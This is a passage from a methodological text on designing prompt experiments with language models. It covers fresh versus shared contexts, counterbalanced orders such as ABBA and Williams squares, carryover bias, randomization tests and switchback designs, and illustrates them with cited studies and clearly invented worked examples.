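Salvi and Wolfson (2026), in *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, needed a much stricter procedure because they measured the hardware instead of the replies. They gave 20 emotional and 20 neutral prompts to two models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 70B, and recorded when the processor slowed down to limit its temperature or power use. After every trial, they restarted the server program running the model, cleared the operating system's file cache and waited two to five seconds. They rebooted the computer between the emotional and neutral sets. They repeated this eight times for each model, alternating which set came first.

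Such precautions would be excessive for most prompt experiments, where the scored result is the text of the reply. Here, one trial could affect the next by leaving the processor warm, and a new message list would not prevent that. Unlike text, heat dissipates with time, but a pause of a few seconds may have been too short, so trials within the same set could still have influenced each other.

Salvi and Wolfson also ran the larger model without restarting the server between prompts, and treated each series of 20 prompts as one long measurement. They kept the reboot between conditions. The two procedures found different things:

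| Measure of processor slowdown | Restart after every prompt | No restarts within a series |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | No consistent difference | About 5% higher for emotional prompts |
| Trend over time | Steeper for neutral prompts | No clear difference |

The difference in average rate was significant in only one of the two tests. The procedures also used different units of analysis, single prompts in one and whole series in the other, so the restarts may not explain the change in results. Salvi and Wolfson interpret the differences as possible signs of something like emotion, but they acknowledge that the emotional and neutral prompts also differed in vocabulary and grammar, a confound that restarting the server can't remove.

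### What fresh contexts can't show

Salvi and Wolfson say their second procedure addresses a different question from the first, and shared conversations likewise address a different question from fresh contexts. PsychScanner recommends shared conversations for experiments that present material and test the model on it later, or that correct the model after each trial. Clearing the context in those experiments would remove the earlier material or corrections whose effects the researcher wants to study.

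In the running example, several hundred trials in fresh contexts would give a good estimate of how much the added sentence changes the first answer in a new conversation, but no evidence about its effect on later turns. The models in the Hankache experiment often stopped following a format instruction that appeared only at the start of a long conversation. An experimenter who tested that instruction only in fresh contexts could have concluded that the models followed it reliably.

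A reset loses this information, but fresh contexts are usually cheaper to run. If each question has 30 tokens and each reply has 50, ten trials in fresh contexts use 300 input tokens in total. Ten trials in one shared conversation use 3,900, because each request includes all the earlier questions and replies.

An experimenter studying longer conversations can reset each trial to a saved history instead of an empty one. For instance, every trial could begin with a copy of the same 20-turn conversation, followed by a question with or without the added sentence. No trial could then affect another through the context window. The result would apply to that history, and the experimenter would need to repeat the comparison with others to find out how widely it holds.

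## Balancing the order of conditions

When an experiment needs the conditions to share a conversation, the experimenter can't reset the context between trials but can choose their order. Counterbalancing the order means that each condition appears equally often in each position and follows each of the other conditions equally often.

The smallest case has two trials, one under each condition. Suppose the rate of admissions is 10 percentage points higher on the second turn than on the first, whatever the condition. This is sequential confounding. In the order AB, the rates are 40% under A and 80% under B, a difference of 40 points. In the order BA, they are 70% under B and 50% under A, a difference of 20. The true difference is 30, so the two orders are wrong by 10 points in opposite directions, and running half the conversations in each order gives the correct average.

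### ABBA and a steady trend

With four trials, the experimenter can balance positions within one conversation. Suppose now that the rate rises by 5 points each turn, again under either condition.

| Turn | Rise | ABAB | ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A: 40% | A: 40% |
| 2 | 5 | B: 75% | B: 75% |
| 3 | 10 | A: 50% | B: 80% |
| 4 | 15 | B: 85% | A: 55% |
| Average under A | | 45% | 47.5% |
| Average under B | | 80% | 77.5% |
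| Difference | | 35 points | 30 points |

In ABAB, the A trials have an average position of 2 and the B trials an average position of 3, so a straight-line trend adds one more step to B's average than to A's. A longer alternating series doesn't help, because each B trial still comes one turn after its A trial. In ABBA, both conditions have an average position of 2.5, so the trend adds the same amount to each average.

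ABBA generally doesn't fully cancel a trend that isn't a straight line. If the rate rises by 10 points after the first turn and then stays level, ABBA gives 40% and 50% under A and 80% twice under B, a difference of 35 points rather than 30. Something like this is plausible, since Temkit found the same average shift after 5 turns as after 50. Following ABBA with its mirror image BAAB gives ABBABAAB, the order used in the first eight trials of the invented ten-trial table. This order cancels both a linear trend and one that grows with the square of the position, because the squares of the A positions (1, 4, 6 and 7) add up to 102, as do those of the B positions (2, 3, 5 and 8). To cancel a trend of any shape, the experimenter can run ABBA in half the conversations and BAAB in the other half, so that each condition occupies each turn equally often.

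### The preceding condition

ABBA also balances the immediately preceding condition under the additive carryover model, in which a B trial adds c to the next trial. The first A trial follows nothing and the second follows B. The first B trial follows A and the second follows B. So one of the two trials under each condition receives c:

average under A = m + c/2

average under B = m + d + c/2

The difference between the averages is d, as it should be. With c at 10 points, the averages are 45% and 75%. ABAB would give 45% and 70%, because only A trials follow B trials in that order.

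This result treats the first turn as if it had followed an A trial. If A trials also affect the next turn, the order is slightly unbalanced. Suppose a confident guess under A lowers the rate on the next turn by 6 points. In ABBA, the only trial that follows an A trial is a B trial, so the average under B falls by 3 points and the average under A doesn't change. The experimenter can correct this by starting the conversation with an extra, unscored A trial. The four scored trials then include each possible pair once: A after A, B after A, B after B, and A after B.

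The additive assumption matters too. If the added sentence carries over only to A trials, ABBA gives 45% under A and 70% under B, a difference of 25 points.

Putting each condition in each position equally often can upset the balance of which conditions precede it. In BAAB, only an A trial follows a B trial, so that order gives d − c/2. Mixing it equally with ABBA gives d − c/4. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, course notes on experiments that give each subject several treatments in turn, includes four orders that together balance both: ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Across the four, each condition occupies each position twice, and each of the consecutive pairs AA, AB, BA and BB occurs three times.

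### Carryover that accumulates

So far, a B trial has influenced only the next trial. But earlier text stays in the context window, so its influence may build up. Suppose that each earlier B turn adds k to every later reply, under either condition. With k at 10 points, ABBA gives these rates:

| Turn | Condition | Earlier B turns | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | B | 0 | 70% |
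| 3 | B | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | A | 2 | 60% |

The A trials have an average of one earlier B turn, and the B trials an average of half a turn. The measured difference is therefore

(m + d + k/2) − (m + k) = d − k/2

or 25 points instead of 30.

No other schedule with equal numbers of trials and equal average positions does better. Take any such schedule with n trials under each condition:

1. The first B trial has no B trials before it and the last has n − 1, so the average is (n − 1)/2. By the same count, an A trial has an average of (n − 1)/2 earlier A trials.
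2. The average position of all 2n trials is n + 1/2. Since both conditions have this average position, a trial under either one has an average of n − 1/2 trials before it.
3. For an A trial, the earlier trials that aren't A trials must be B trials. Their average number is (n − 1/2) − (n − 1)/2, which is n/2.

A B trial can't precede itself, so on average the B trials have half a B turn fewer before them than the A trials do. This gives a bias of −k/2 for any n, so lengthening the conversation doesn't reduce it. The four Penn State orders don't reduce it either, because their individual errors differ but average −k/2.

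In ABAB, the A and B trials both have an average of half a B turn before them, so drift caused by earlier B turns affects both conditions equally on average. This balance depends on the A trials coming earlier, which also exposes the comparison to any steady trend over the conversation. An experimenter choosing between ABAB and ABBA would have to know in advance whether the replies were drifting because of the B turns or because of the length of the conversation.

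If each earlier A turn also added an amount j, the bias would be (j − k)/2. When j equals k, accumulation is another steady trend, and giving A and B the same average position cancels it. The build-up also can't continue indefinitely, because a rate can't exceed 100%. In the extreme case where only the first B turn adds anything, ABBA again gives 30 points.

### Latin squares and Williams squares

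Suppose the experimenter adds two conditions to the running example. Condition C adds "Give your best guess" to the question, and condition D adds "Answer in one word". Four conditions have 24 possible orders. Using all of them would balance order as fully as four trials allow, but far fewer are enough to balance position.

A Latin square does it in four. It arranges the conditions in rows and columns so that each occurs once in every row and once in every column. Here each row is one conversation and each column is one turn. The simplest version starts with ABCD and moves the first letter to the end for each new row:

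| Conversation | Cyclic Latin square | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

The cyclic square balances each condition's position but not which condition precedes it. B comes right before C in three out of four conversations, and C comes first in the rest. If B adds 10 points to the next trial, the average under C rises by 7.5 points, while the averages under A and D don't change. The experimenter would attribute those 7.5 points to "Give your best guess".

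A Williams square also makes every condition follow every other condition exactly once. Williams (1949) showed how to build such designs in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. For four conditions numbered 1 to 4, the first row is 1, 2, 4, 3. Each later row adds 1 to every number in the row above, with 4 becoming 1. The first row starts with 1, then alternates between the lowest and highest remaining numbers, so for six conditions it is 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. The documentation for SAS, a statistics program, uses this six-condition row.

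The first row, 1, 2, 4, 3, works because each step along it is a different size. Going from 1 to 2 is a step of 1, from 2 to 4 a step of 2, and from 4 to 3 a step of 3, counting past 4 back to 1. Each later row adds 1 to every condition number in the row above, so each step size starts once from each condition, which produces all 12 ordered pairs. The cyclic square has only steps of 1, so it repeats the same four pairs.

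With an odd number of conditions, a single row that used each step once would end on the condition it started with. For three conditions, steps of 1 and 2 lead from condition 1 to condition 2 and back to condition 1. Williams's designs therefore need twice as many orders as conditions when the number of conditions is odd, so three conditions need six orders.

Even a Williams square doesn't remove carryover from the plain averages, because no condition follows itself. In the example, B raises the averages under A, C and D by 2.5 points each but not its own, so the difference between B and A is 27.5 points. Williams designed the squares so that researchers could estimate the carryover and adjust for it. Penn State gives another remedy, which is to repeat the last condition of every row, as in ABDCC. Each condition then follows every condition once, including itself, so the carryover adds the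 same amount to all four averages.

These squares don't balance which condition came two turns earlier. In the Williams square above, B comes two turns before A once and two turns before C once, but never two turns before D. Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* works through a design in which the difference between two conditions' averages still includes a third of the difference between their two-turn carryover effects. The course notes usually treat this longer carryover as negligible when one-turn carryover is negligible, but note that this may depend on the washout period. A conversation has no washout period, and in Li and Ding's experiment Claude's last three verdicts all influenced the next one. Williams also gives designs that balance any number of preceding conditions, provided their effects add up. With four conditions, these designs need 12 orders.

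### Balancing material inside one prompt

Researchers already use these methods with language models, though mostly not for conditions that alternate across turns. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases. The prompt listed ten therapeutic frameworks, such as psychodynamic or cognitive-behavioural, and the model chose which to write from. Because models may favour options near the start or end of a list, the researchers ordered the frameworks by a Williams square with ten rows. They used each row three times per case, so each model had 30 runs per case and 450 in total.

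Every reply came from a fresh context, so the square balanced only the positions of ten items within one message. All the models received the same set of orders, so a difference between models couldn't have come from one getting a more favourable order.

The order of the list still affected individual replies, which complicated one of the study's comparisons. The researchers measured how varied a set of texts was by converting the similarities between them into an equivalent number of completely distinct texts. On average, 16 replies from 16 different models were equivalent to 1.69 distinct texts, and 16 replies from a single model were equivalent to 1.43. But the 16 models in each run all saw the list in the same order, whereas the single model's replies came from several orders. The changing order therefore accounts for some of the single model's variety, so the gap of 0.26 is a lower bound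 on how much using different models added. The researchers couldn't calculate the single-model figure for a fixed order because they had run each order only three times.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, used a smaller but more revealing design. Each prompt gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different answers, such as Agile and Waterfall, two ways of managing a project. One document served as an older official guideline and the other as a newer team update. Fitch wanted to separate the effect of these roles from the effect of reading order, and also had to account for the possibility that a model may favor one of the words regardless of either.

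The score e is the log-probability of Waterfall minus the log-probability of Agile, so a positive score favours Waterfall. Fitch measured it in four versions of each prompt:

| Score | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Older: Agile | Newer: Waterfall |
| e2 | Newer: Waterfall | Older: Agile |
| e3 | Older: Waterfall | Newer: Agile |
| e4 | Newer: Agile | Older: Waterfall |

Three combinations of the scores separate the influences:

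word preference = (e1 + e2 + e3 + e4)/4

role = (e1 + e2 − e3 − e4)/4

position = (e1 − e2 − e3 + e4)/4

To see why, let w be the preference for the word Waterfall, f the advantage of being in the newer document, and p the advantage of coming last. Then e1 = w + f + p, e2 = w + f − p, e3 = w − f − p and e4 = w − f + p. In the position formula, the w terms and the f terms cancel, leaving p. A fourth combination, (e1 − e2 + e3 − e4)/4, should be zero if the three influences add up, so it serves as a check on that assumption.

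Swapping the documents without swapping the words would have given only e1 and e2. Half the difference between them is p, so the position effect would be correct, but their average is w + f, which mixes the role with the word preference. In a pilot without full counterbalancing, word preference created an artificial swing of 1.58 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-odds: a preference of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1.)

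Fitch tested 13 pairs of words in ten wordings of the prompt. The position effect was negative in all ten, meaning that the model favoured the first document, and ranged from −0.172 to −0.884 nats. If the model had no other preference, the first document's word would get about 54% of the two words' combined probability at the smallest effect and 71% at the largest. Part of this range may come from the design. When the documents had different wordings, Fitch averaged over both ways of assigning the wordings to them, which could have reduced the measured effect. Fitch could not do this when the documents had identical wording. In the wording that Fitch considered the cleanest test, the effect of role was 1.054 nats and the effect of position was −0.265.

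The study covers only one small model and short English prompts about project management. Still, its results are a reason to counterbalance each new prompt rather than measure the order effect once and subtract it from later results, since a change of wording can alter the effect several-fold.

Both studies balance material inside one prompt, where the model reads everything before it replies. They don't show how well a balanced schedule works when conditions alternate across turns and the model's own replies are added to the context window. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) comes closer, although it swaps the order of questions rather than conditions. It asks two questions on successive turns, in both orders, and keeps the first answer in the history. It runs the second question after each possible first answer, so the experimenter rather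 than chance determines what the model appears to have said.

*StochasT* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, also reorders turns. It evaluates each four-turn conversation in the four orders of a Williams square. One advantage is that every turn comes first once, so the results include an answer to each question without any history. The square also ensures that each turn immediately follows each of the others equally often. Each turn still influences the next one, so the paper's claim that the square eliminates carryover from the preceding turn is too strong.

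### Unequal carryover in AB/BA designs

The difference between averaging carryover and removing it is clearest with two trials per conversation. Suppose half the conversations run AB and half run BA. Suppose also that the sentence added in B raises the rate on a following A trial by 10 points, while the plain question in A does not affect a following B trial.

| Order | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
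| AB | A: 40% | B: 70% |
| BA | B: 70% | A: 50% |

The first turns alone give the correct difference of 30 points, and the second turns give 20. Pooling the two turns gives 45% under A and 70% under B, so the difference is 25 points and half of the carryover remains as bias. If a plain question had also raised the rate on a following B trial by 10 points, the second turns would have given 80% under B and 50% under A, and pooling would have given the correct 30. Carryover therefore biases the pooled difference only when it is unequal in the two orders.

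Medical researchers don't generally rely on balanced orders to deal with carryover. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) describes trials on a single person in blocks of one A period and one B period, such as ABBABA. It reports that researchers mostly recommend such trials for treatments without carryover.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what happens when there is some. Their subject is the survey experiment in which each respondent answers under both conditions, half in each order. They define the carryover gap, δ, as the average carryover after A minus the average carryover after B. If τ is the true effect, then

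difference on turn 1 = τ

difference on turn 2 = τ + δ

pooled difference = τ + δ/2

In the example above, δ is −10 points, which gives the pooled figure of 25. Their result holds even if carryover varies from person to person, as long as average carryover is the same for both orders. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, so the chance that the interval contains the true effect falls towards zero.

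#### Why the carryover test is weak

One precaution is to test whether the turn-2 difference departs from the turn-1 difference, and to pool them only if it doesn't. In the running example, the test would have to detect a 10-point gap between two uncertain differences. If replies are uncorrelated, an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% level requires about 715 conversations in each order, whereas detecting the effect of the added sentence from the first turns requires about 40.

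Liu and Zhang show that we should expect the same problem in most survey experiments. The gap is usually smaller than the treatment effect, and estimates of it are noisier. People who give a high answer the first time tend to give a high one the second time. Comparing each person with themselves removes these lasting differences between people, which makes the pooled estimate precise, but the same differences add noise to the carryover test. In one survey of 453 people about government spending, the smallest treatment effect detectable with 80% power was 0.20 points on a three-point scale, and the smallest detectable gap was 0.34. When Liu and Zhang altered the data to create a gap of 0.20, the test didn't detect it.

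Using the test to decide whether to pool also makes the reported confidence interval too narrow. With figures based on the same survey, an interval that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 92.4% of the time when there was no gap, and only 43.3% when the gap was 0.19. Liu and Zhang advise against choosing the analysis this way.

The case for pooling is weaker with language models than with people. A second answer from the same person is valuable because people differ so much, but every fresh context starts from the same model. If the two replies in a conversation are uncorrelated, 100 two-turn conversations are about as precise as 200 trials in fresh contexts, which have no carryover. The second turn is therefore useful mainly for studying how the model behaves after an earlier turn.

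#### How large a gap would change the conclusion

Instead of testing whether the gap is zero, Liu and Zhang recommend calculating how large it would have to be to overturn the result. A gap of δ changes the pooled estimate by δ/2, so the corrected estimate is the pooled one minus δ/2, with the same standard error. It stops being significant at the 5% level when it falls to 1.96 standard errors. As a multiple of the pooled estimate, the smallest gap that does this is

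2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|)

where t is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error.

Suppose the pooled difference in the running example is 25 points with a standard error of 5, so t is 5. The formula gives about 1.22, or a gap of 30 points. The gap would have to be positive, because a negative gap means that pooling has understated the effect. If A trials had no carryover, a gap of +30 would mean that a preceding B trial lowered the rate under A from 40% to 10%. An experimenter who finds such strong contrast implausible can conclude that the sentence raises the rate of admissions.

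Liu and Zhang applied the formula to significant results from eight papers. The absolute gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled estimate, and the gap needed to overturn a result averaged 1.17 times the estimate. In one paper, the gap exceeded the threshold (0.52 against 0.43), but pooling had made the effect look smaller. The method therefore supports most of the published conclusions about whether an effect was positive or negative.

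The sensitivity analysis doesn't correct the size of an effect, and gaps from surveys of people may be a poor guide to language models. In the limiting case, where the added sentence affects the next A turn as much as its own turn, the AB/BA design gives a pooled difference of 15 points and a gap of −30 between the two orders, twice the size of the pooled estimate. The analysis would correctly support the conclusion that the sentence raises the rate, but the reported effect would be half its true size.

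## Randomized schedules and the tests they allow

ABBA and the Williams squares fix the order of conditions in advance. An experimenter can instead draw the order at random, which makes it unlikely that an outside event, such as a model update, will coincide with the changes of condition. A random draw also allows a statistical test that makes no assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Manolov and colleagues cite two reviews in which 51% and 59% of alternating-treatments studies randomized the order.

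### Three ways to draw an order

Suppose the experimenter wants ten trials, five under each condition. The simplest method is to write five As and five Bs on cards and shuffle them. This unrestricted scheme has 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 equally likely orders.

One of the 252 possible orders is AAAAABBBBB, which Tanious and Onghena use as an example of an undesirable draw because it gives little protection against outside events. The chance of drawing it or its mirror image is below 1%, but two-thirds of the orders contain at least three trials in a row under one condition.

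A common restriction allows no more than two trials of the same condition in a row, which leaves 84 orders. Under this restriction, each condition's five trials form runs of one or two. There are 3 ways to make three runs, 4 ways to make four runs and 1 way to make five. Runs of A and B alternate, so the number of runs is either equal for the two conditions or differs by one. Equal numbers give 2 × (3×3 + 4×4 + 1×1) = 52 orders, and numbers that differ by one give 2 × (3×4 + 4×1) = 32.

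The experimenter can give each of the 84 permitted orders an equal chance by reshuffling the cards until their order satisfies the rule. Tossing a coin before each trial, and overriding any toss that would break the rule, makes some orders more likely than others, and the later test would have to account for that.

The strictest of the three schemes divides the ten trials into five blocks of two and tosses a coin for each block to choose between AB and BA. This gives 2^5 = 32 possible orders. All of them satisfy the two-in-a-row rule, but that rule also allows orders that paired blocks can't produce, such as AABABBABBA.

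The p-value of a randomization test is the proportion of possible orders that would have given a difference at least as large as the observed one. The order actually used is always one of them, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1 divided by the number of possible orders. Restrictions on the schedule reduce that number and so raise the smallest p-value the test can give.

| Scheme | Possible orders | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
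|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| At most two in a row | 84 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Five AB-or-BA blocks | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

The two-sided values are twice as large because every order has a mirror image that gives the opposite difference. Therefore, with five paired blocks, a two-sided test can't reach the usual 5% level however large the effect is. A sixth block lowers the minimum p-value to 2/64, or 0.031.

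This limit matters in clinical work. Tanious and Onghena reanalyse the case of a woman whose mood suffered while she took oral contraceptives. She took a hormone supplement for three menstrual cycles and a placebo for three, with at most two cycles of either in a row. Only 14 orders satisfy that rule, so the p-value could not have been below 0.071. Her mood was slightly worse with the supplement, and p was 11/14. Saul and Norbury (2021), in *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions*, had only eight possible schedules for each child in a speech study, so each child's p-value could not be below 0.125. They pooled p-values across children to get around this.

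A prompt experimenter can usually just run more trials. Twenty paired blocks have over a million possible orders.

### How much carryover each scheme lets through

As shown earlier, strict alternation in a long series gives an estimate of d − c, where d is the isolated effect and c is the carryover. If d is 30 points and c is 10, the estimate is 20, which is 10 points too low. Paired blocks halve this bias.

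In a paired block, the second trial always follows the other condition. The first trial follows the last trial of the previous block, which is equally likely to be A or B. An A trial is equally likely to come first or second in its block, so in a long series the chance that it follows a B trial is

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

For a B trial, the chance of following another B trial is

½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼

The average under A is therefore m + ¾c and the average under B is m + d + ¼c. The difference is d − c/2, or 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Adding more blocks doesn't reduce the bias.

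Looser schemes are less affected by carryover because they force fewer switches between treatments. For ten trials, the expected difference is about 26 points if at most two trials in a row can use the same treatment, and 29 points with no restriction. So limiting repeats, which protects the comparison against a model update, also makes it more vulnerable to carryover.

The experimenter could also toss a coin for every trial and accept whatever numbers of A and B trials result. Each trial's condition is then independent of the previous one. On average, half of the A trials and half of the B trials follow a B trial, so the expected rates are m + c/2 for A and m + d + c/2 for B. The difference is d, the isolated effect.

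This result is exact for the expected score on each trial, but the plain difference between the two averages is still off by c/N in a series of N trials, or 1 point for ten trials here. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, weight each score by the inverse of the probability of its condition. For the coin tosses, this means dividing each condition's total by the number of trials expected under it (five out of ten) rather than the number that occurred. The estimate is then correct on average even if the influence of B turns accumulates, a problem that biased every balanced schedule in the previous section. But it is noisier, because the split is often uneven. In ten tosses, one condition gets seven or more trials about a third of the time.

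All this assumes that carryover adds the same amount under both conditions. If the added sentence carries over only to A turns, a schedule set by coin tosses gives a 25-point difference, as ABBA did.

### A randomization test, step by step

The ten-trial schedule in the earlier table of invented data was ABBABAABAB, which divides into the blocks AB, BA, BA, AB and AB. Suppose the experimenter drew it at random from the 32 possible orders. Each figure below is the percentage of 20 replies that expressed uncertainty.

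| Block | Order | Fresh: A | Fresh: B | B − A | Shared: A | Shared: B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | 40 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | BA | 35 | 75 | 40 | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 3 | BA | 50 | 65 | 15 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 4 | AB | 35 | 80 | 45 | 65 | 70 | 5 |
| 5 | AB | 40 | 60 | 20 | 75 | 70 | −5 |

The test for the fresh contexts has four steps:

1. Before collecting any data, choose a statistic. Here it is the average under B minus the average under A, because the experimenter expects the sentence to raise the rate.
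2. Calculate it for the order that was used. The five differences average 30 points.
3. Leave the ten percentages in their original places, relabel them according to another of the 32 orders, and calculate the statistic again. If block 3 had been AB, its 65% would count as an A result and its 50% as a B result. Its difference would be −15 and the average would fall to 24. Do this for all 32 orders.
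4. Count the orders that give 30 or more, including the one used. Every block favoured B, so changing any label lowers the average. Only one order qualifies, and p is 1/32, or 0.031.

In the shared conversations, the five differences have sizes 30, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the observed average is 8 points. The average would be 10 if all five were positive and 8 if one of the 5s were negative, which can happen in four ways. Every other order gives a lower average, so p is 5/32, or 0.16. The test doesn't reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, even though the added sentence has an isolated effect of 30 points. A large p-value therefore isn't evidence that a prompt has no effect.

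Manolov and Onghena (2023) point out in *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* that the relabelling has to match how the experimenter drew the order. In the fresh contexts, every B figure is higher than every A figure, so the same data would have given a p-value of 1/84 under the two-in-a-row scheme and 1/252 under the unrestricted one. An experimenter who tossed a coin for each block can't claim the smaller p-value afterwards.

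The experimenter has more freedom in choosing the statistic, provided the choice is made in advance. For effects that are delayed, gradual or temporary, Manolov and Onghena build statistics from a "response function", a list of numbers giving the expected shape of the effect over time. If the delay is unknown, a researcher can try several delays, but should then correct the p-values for multiple testing.

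The randomization test keeps the replies fixed and reshuffles only the labels, so any dependence between replies is the same under every relabelling. The test therefore doesn't require independent replies, as a standard t-test does. This makes it useful in a shared conversation, where one reply can influence the next.

A long series has too many possible orders to list, so the experimenter draws a random sample of them. To calculate p, Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, count the sampled orders that give a result at least as large as the observed one, add 1, and divide by the total number of sampled orders plus 1. With 999 sampled orders, the smallest possible p is 1/1000.

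Five blocks are far too few if each trial is a single reply scored 0 or 1. For p to be 1/32, all five B replies would have to admit uncertainty and all five A replies would have to guess. If the isolated rates of admitting uncertainty are 70% for B and 40% for A, and there is no carryover, the chance of that is (0.7 × 0.6)^5, or 1.3%. At those rates, it takes roughly 35 blocks to have an 80% chance of a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

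### The hypothesis under test

The test begins by assuming that each trial's score would have been the same under any schedule the experimenter might have drawn. Bojinov and colleagues state this hypothesis for every combination of present and past conditions. Replies can still vary at random under it, as long as the variation doesn't depend on the schedule.

A small p-value is evidence against that whole statement, which would be false if the added sentence affected the reply on its own turn, the next turn, or both. Carryover alone can therefore lead to rejection. Suppose the sentence has no effect on its own turn but makes the model 20 points less likely to admit uncertainty on the next. Under paired blocks, the expected difference is d − c/2 = 0 + 0.10, so B appears to raise the rate by 10 points. With enough blocks, the test will almost certainly reject the hypothesis, and the experimenter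 may wrongly conclude that the sentence makes replies on its own turn more cautious.

With independent coin tosses, the expected difference in this example is zero, so a misleading rejection is much less likely. But the 5% error rate is guaranteed only when the schedule makes no difference at all. If there is carryover, the test may reject in more than 5% of experiments.

### Describing the size and consistency of a difference

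A p-value doesn't give the size of an effect or show whether it recurred in every block. The average distance between the data paths and the average difference between neighbouring trials, both calculated earlier, describe the size. The average difference between neighbouring trials depends on how the analyst divides the series, and the right division is obvious for paired blocks but not for other orders. Manolov and colleagues give the example of BAABAABABABB, which can be split into BAA-BA-AB-AB-ABB or BA-AB-AAB-AB-ABB. Both splits give five comparisons, so they recommend calculating the difference both ways.

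They also describe a method that accounts for how much results vary within a condition. It fits a trend line to one condition's results, using the median of the slopes between all pairs of points so that one odd result has little influence. It then draws a band around the line and checks whether the other condition's results lie outside the band.

For paired blocks, the analyst can measure consistency by dividing the total variation in the results into three parts. One comes from the difference between conditions and another from differences between blocks. The remainder is large when the effect varies from block to block. For the ten percentages in the table above, the shares are:

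| | Between conditions | Between blocks | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| Shared conversation | 17% | 47% | 36% |

Most of the variation in the fresh contexts comes from the added sentence. In the shared conversation, the largest share comes from differences between blocks, because the rate of admissions rises as the conversation goes on.

A modified Brinley plot shows the same information with one point per block, placing the A result on the horizontal axis and the B result on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal favour B. The shared conversation has one point far above the diagonal, at 40% for A and 70% for B, then three just above it and one just below. Manolov and colleagues explain that when a treatment works best at low baseline values, the points on the left lie furthest above the diagonal. In this invented case, the later A results are high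 because of the sentence in earlier turns, but an analyst could easily conclude from the plot that the sentence helps only when the model is overconfident to begin with.

### Switchback experiments

Online services compare conditions over time in much the same way, but on whole cities. If a ride-hailing company tried a new pricing rule on half its drivers, the rule would also change the demand left for the other half. The company therefore switches the entire city between the old rule and the new one. This is called a switchback experiment.

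Carryover occurs because drivers' positions take time to adjust after a switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) compares a rule that always sends the nearest driver with an optimized rule that keeps drivers available where demand will soon be high. Right after a switch, the nearest-driver rule does unusually well because the drivers are still well placed, while the optimized rule does unusually badly because it starts with badly placed drivers. This is a case of induction, and a simple comparison would underestimate the benefit of the optimized rule.

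The usual remedy is to keep each condition for a block of several periods and discard the first periods of each block, called the burn-in. In a 1938 study of how diet affects cows' milk yield, Brandt similarly dropped the measurements taken just after a change of diet.

Bojinov and colleagues work out how often to switch conditions if carryover lasts for a known number of periods, m. They count a result only if the current period and the m before it all had the same condition. More frequent coin tosses provide more independent comparisons but leave fewer results that count. To minimize the worst-case variance, the experimenter tosses a fair coin about once every m periods, with longer blocks at the start and end. For a twelve-turn conversation with carryover lasting two turns, the experimenter would toss before turns 1, 5, 7 and 9, and on average 7 of the 12 turns would count.

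Discarding turns also changes which effect the experiment measures. Each remaining turn follows a turn in the same condition, so the result is the difference between always using the sentence and never using it, which may not equal the isolated effect.

#### A test of the total effect

Liu and Zhong test whether this all-or-nothing difference is zero in every period. An ordinary randomization test generally can't do this when there is carryover, because it requires what each score would have been under every other order, including mixed orders such as ABB. The hypothesis implies that the scores after AAA and BBB are equal, but it doesn't determine the score after ABB.

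They solve this by relabelling only where the hypothesis determines the missing scores. Before the experiment, the researcher groups neighbouring blocks into sections. Afterwards, the researcher keeps only the sections in which one condition ran throughout, drops the first m periods of each, and relabels each remaining section as a whole. In their example, 20,000 ride requests form 20 blocks of 1,000, each with a fare of $2 or $2.20 a mile, and carryover lasts for at most 200 requests. If each section has two blocks and the fares in the first six blocks are low, low, high, high, low, high, the researcher keeps the first two sections and excludes the third, which is mixed. From these six blocks, the test uses requests 201 to 2,000 and 2,201 to 4,000.

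With fair coins, half of all two-block sections on average are mixed and drop out. If blocks are longer than m, each section can be a single block, and none drop out. A 20-turn conversation with single-block sections of five turns would have four sections and only 16 relabellings. The smallest possible one-sided p would then be 1/16, so the experimenter would need several conversations to get a lower one.

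#### Discarding turns that stay in the context

Hu and Wager don't assume that carryover ever stops completely, only that it fades at a steady rate. Their upper limit on the bias includes the factor

e^(−b/t_mix)

where b is the number of periods discarded after each possible switch and t_mix measures how slowly the system forgets. If t_mix is 2 turns, discarding four turns reduces this factor to 0.14, and discarding eight reduces it to 0.02. The saving in data can be large. Without discarding, a tenfold reduction in error takes about 1,000 times as many periods. With discarding it takes a little over 100 times as many, provided that the effect is about the same in the discarded periods as in the rest.

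They note that their assumption excludes early effects that accumulate or persist. Drivers leave when their trips end, but old turns stay in the context window. Suppose a conversation has five A turns, five B turns and five more A turns. In the limiting case from earlier, where the sentence affects its own turn and every later one, the rate is 40% in the first five turns and 70% in the other ten. Discarding two turns from each block doesn't change the A average of 55% or the difference of 15 points. But if the old condition's influence lasts only one turn, discarding the first turn of each block removes it completely.

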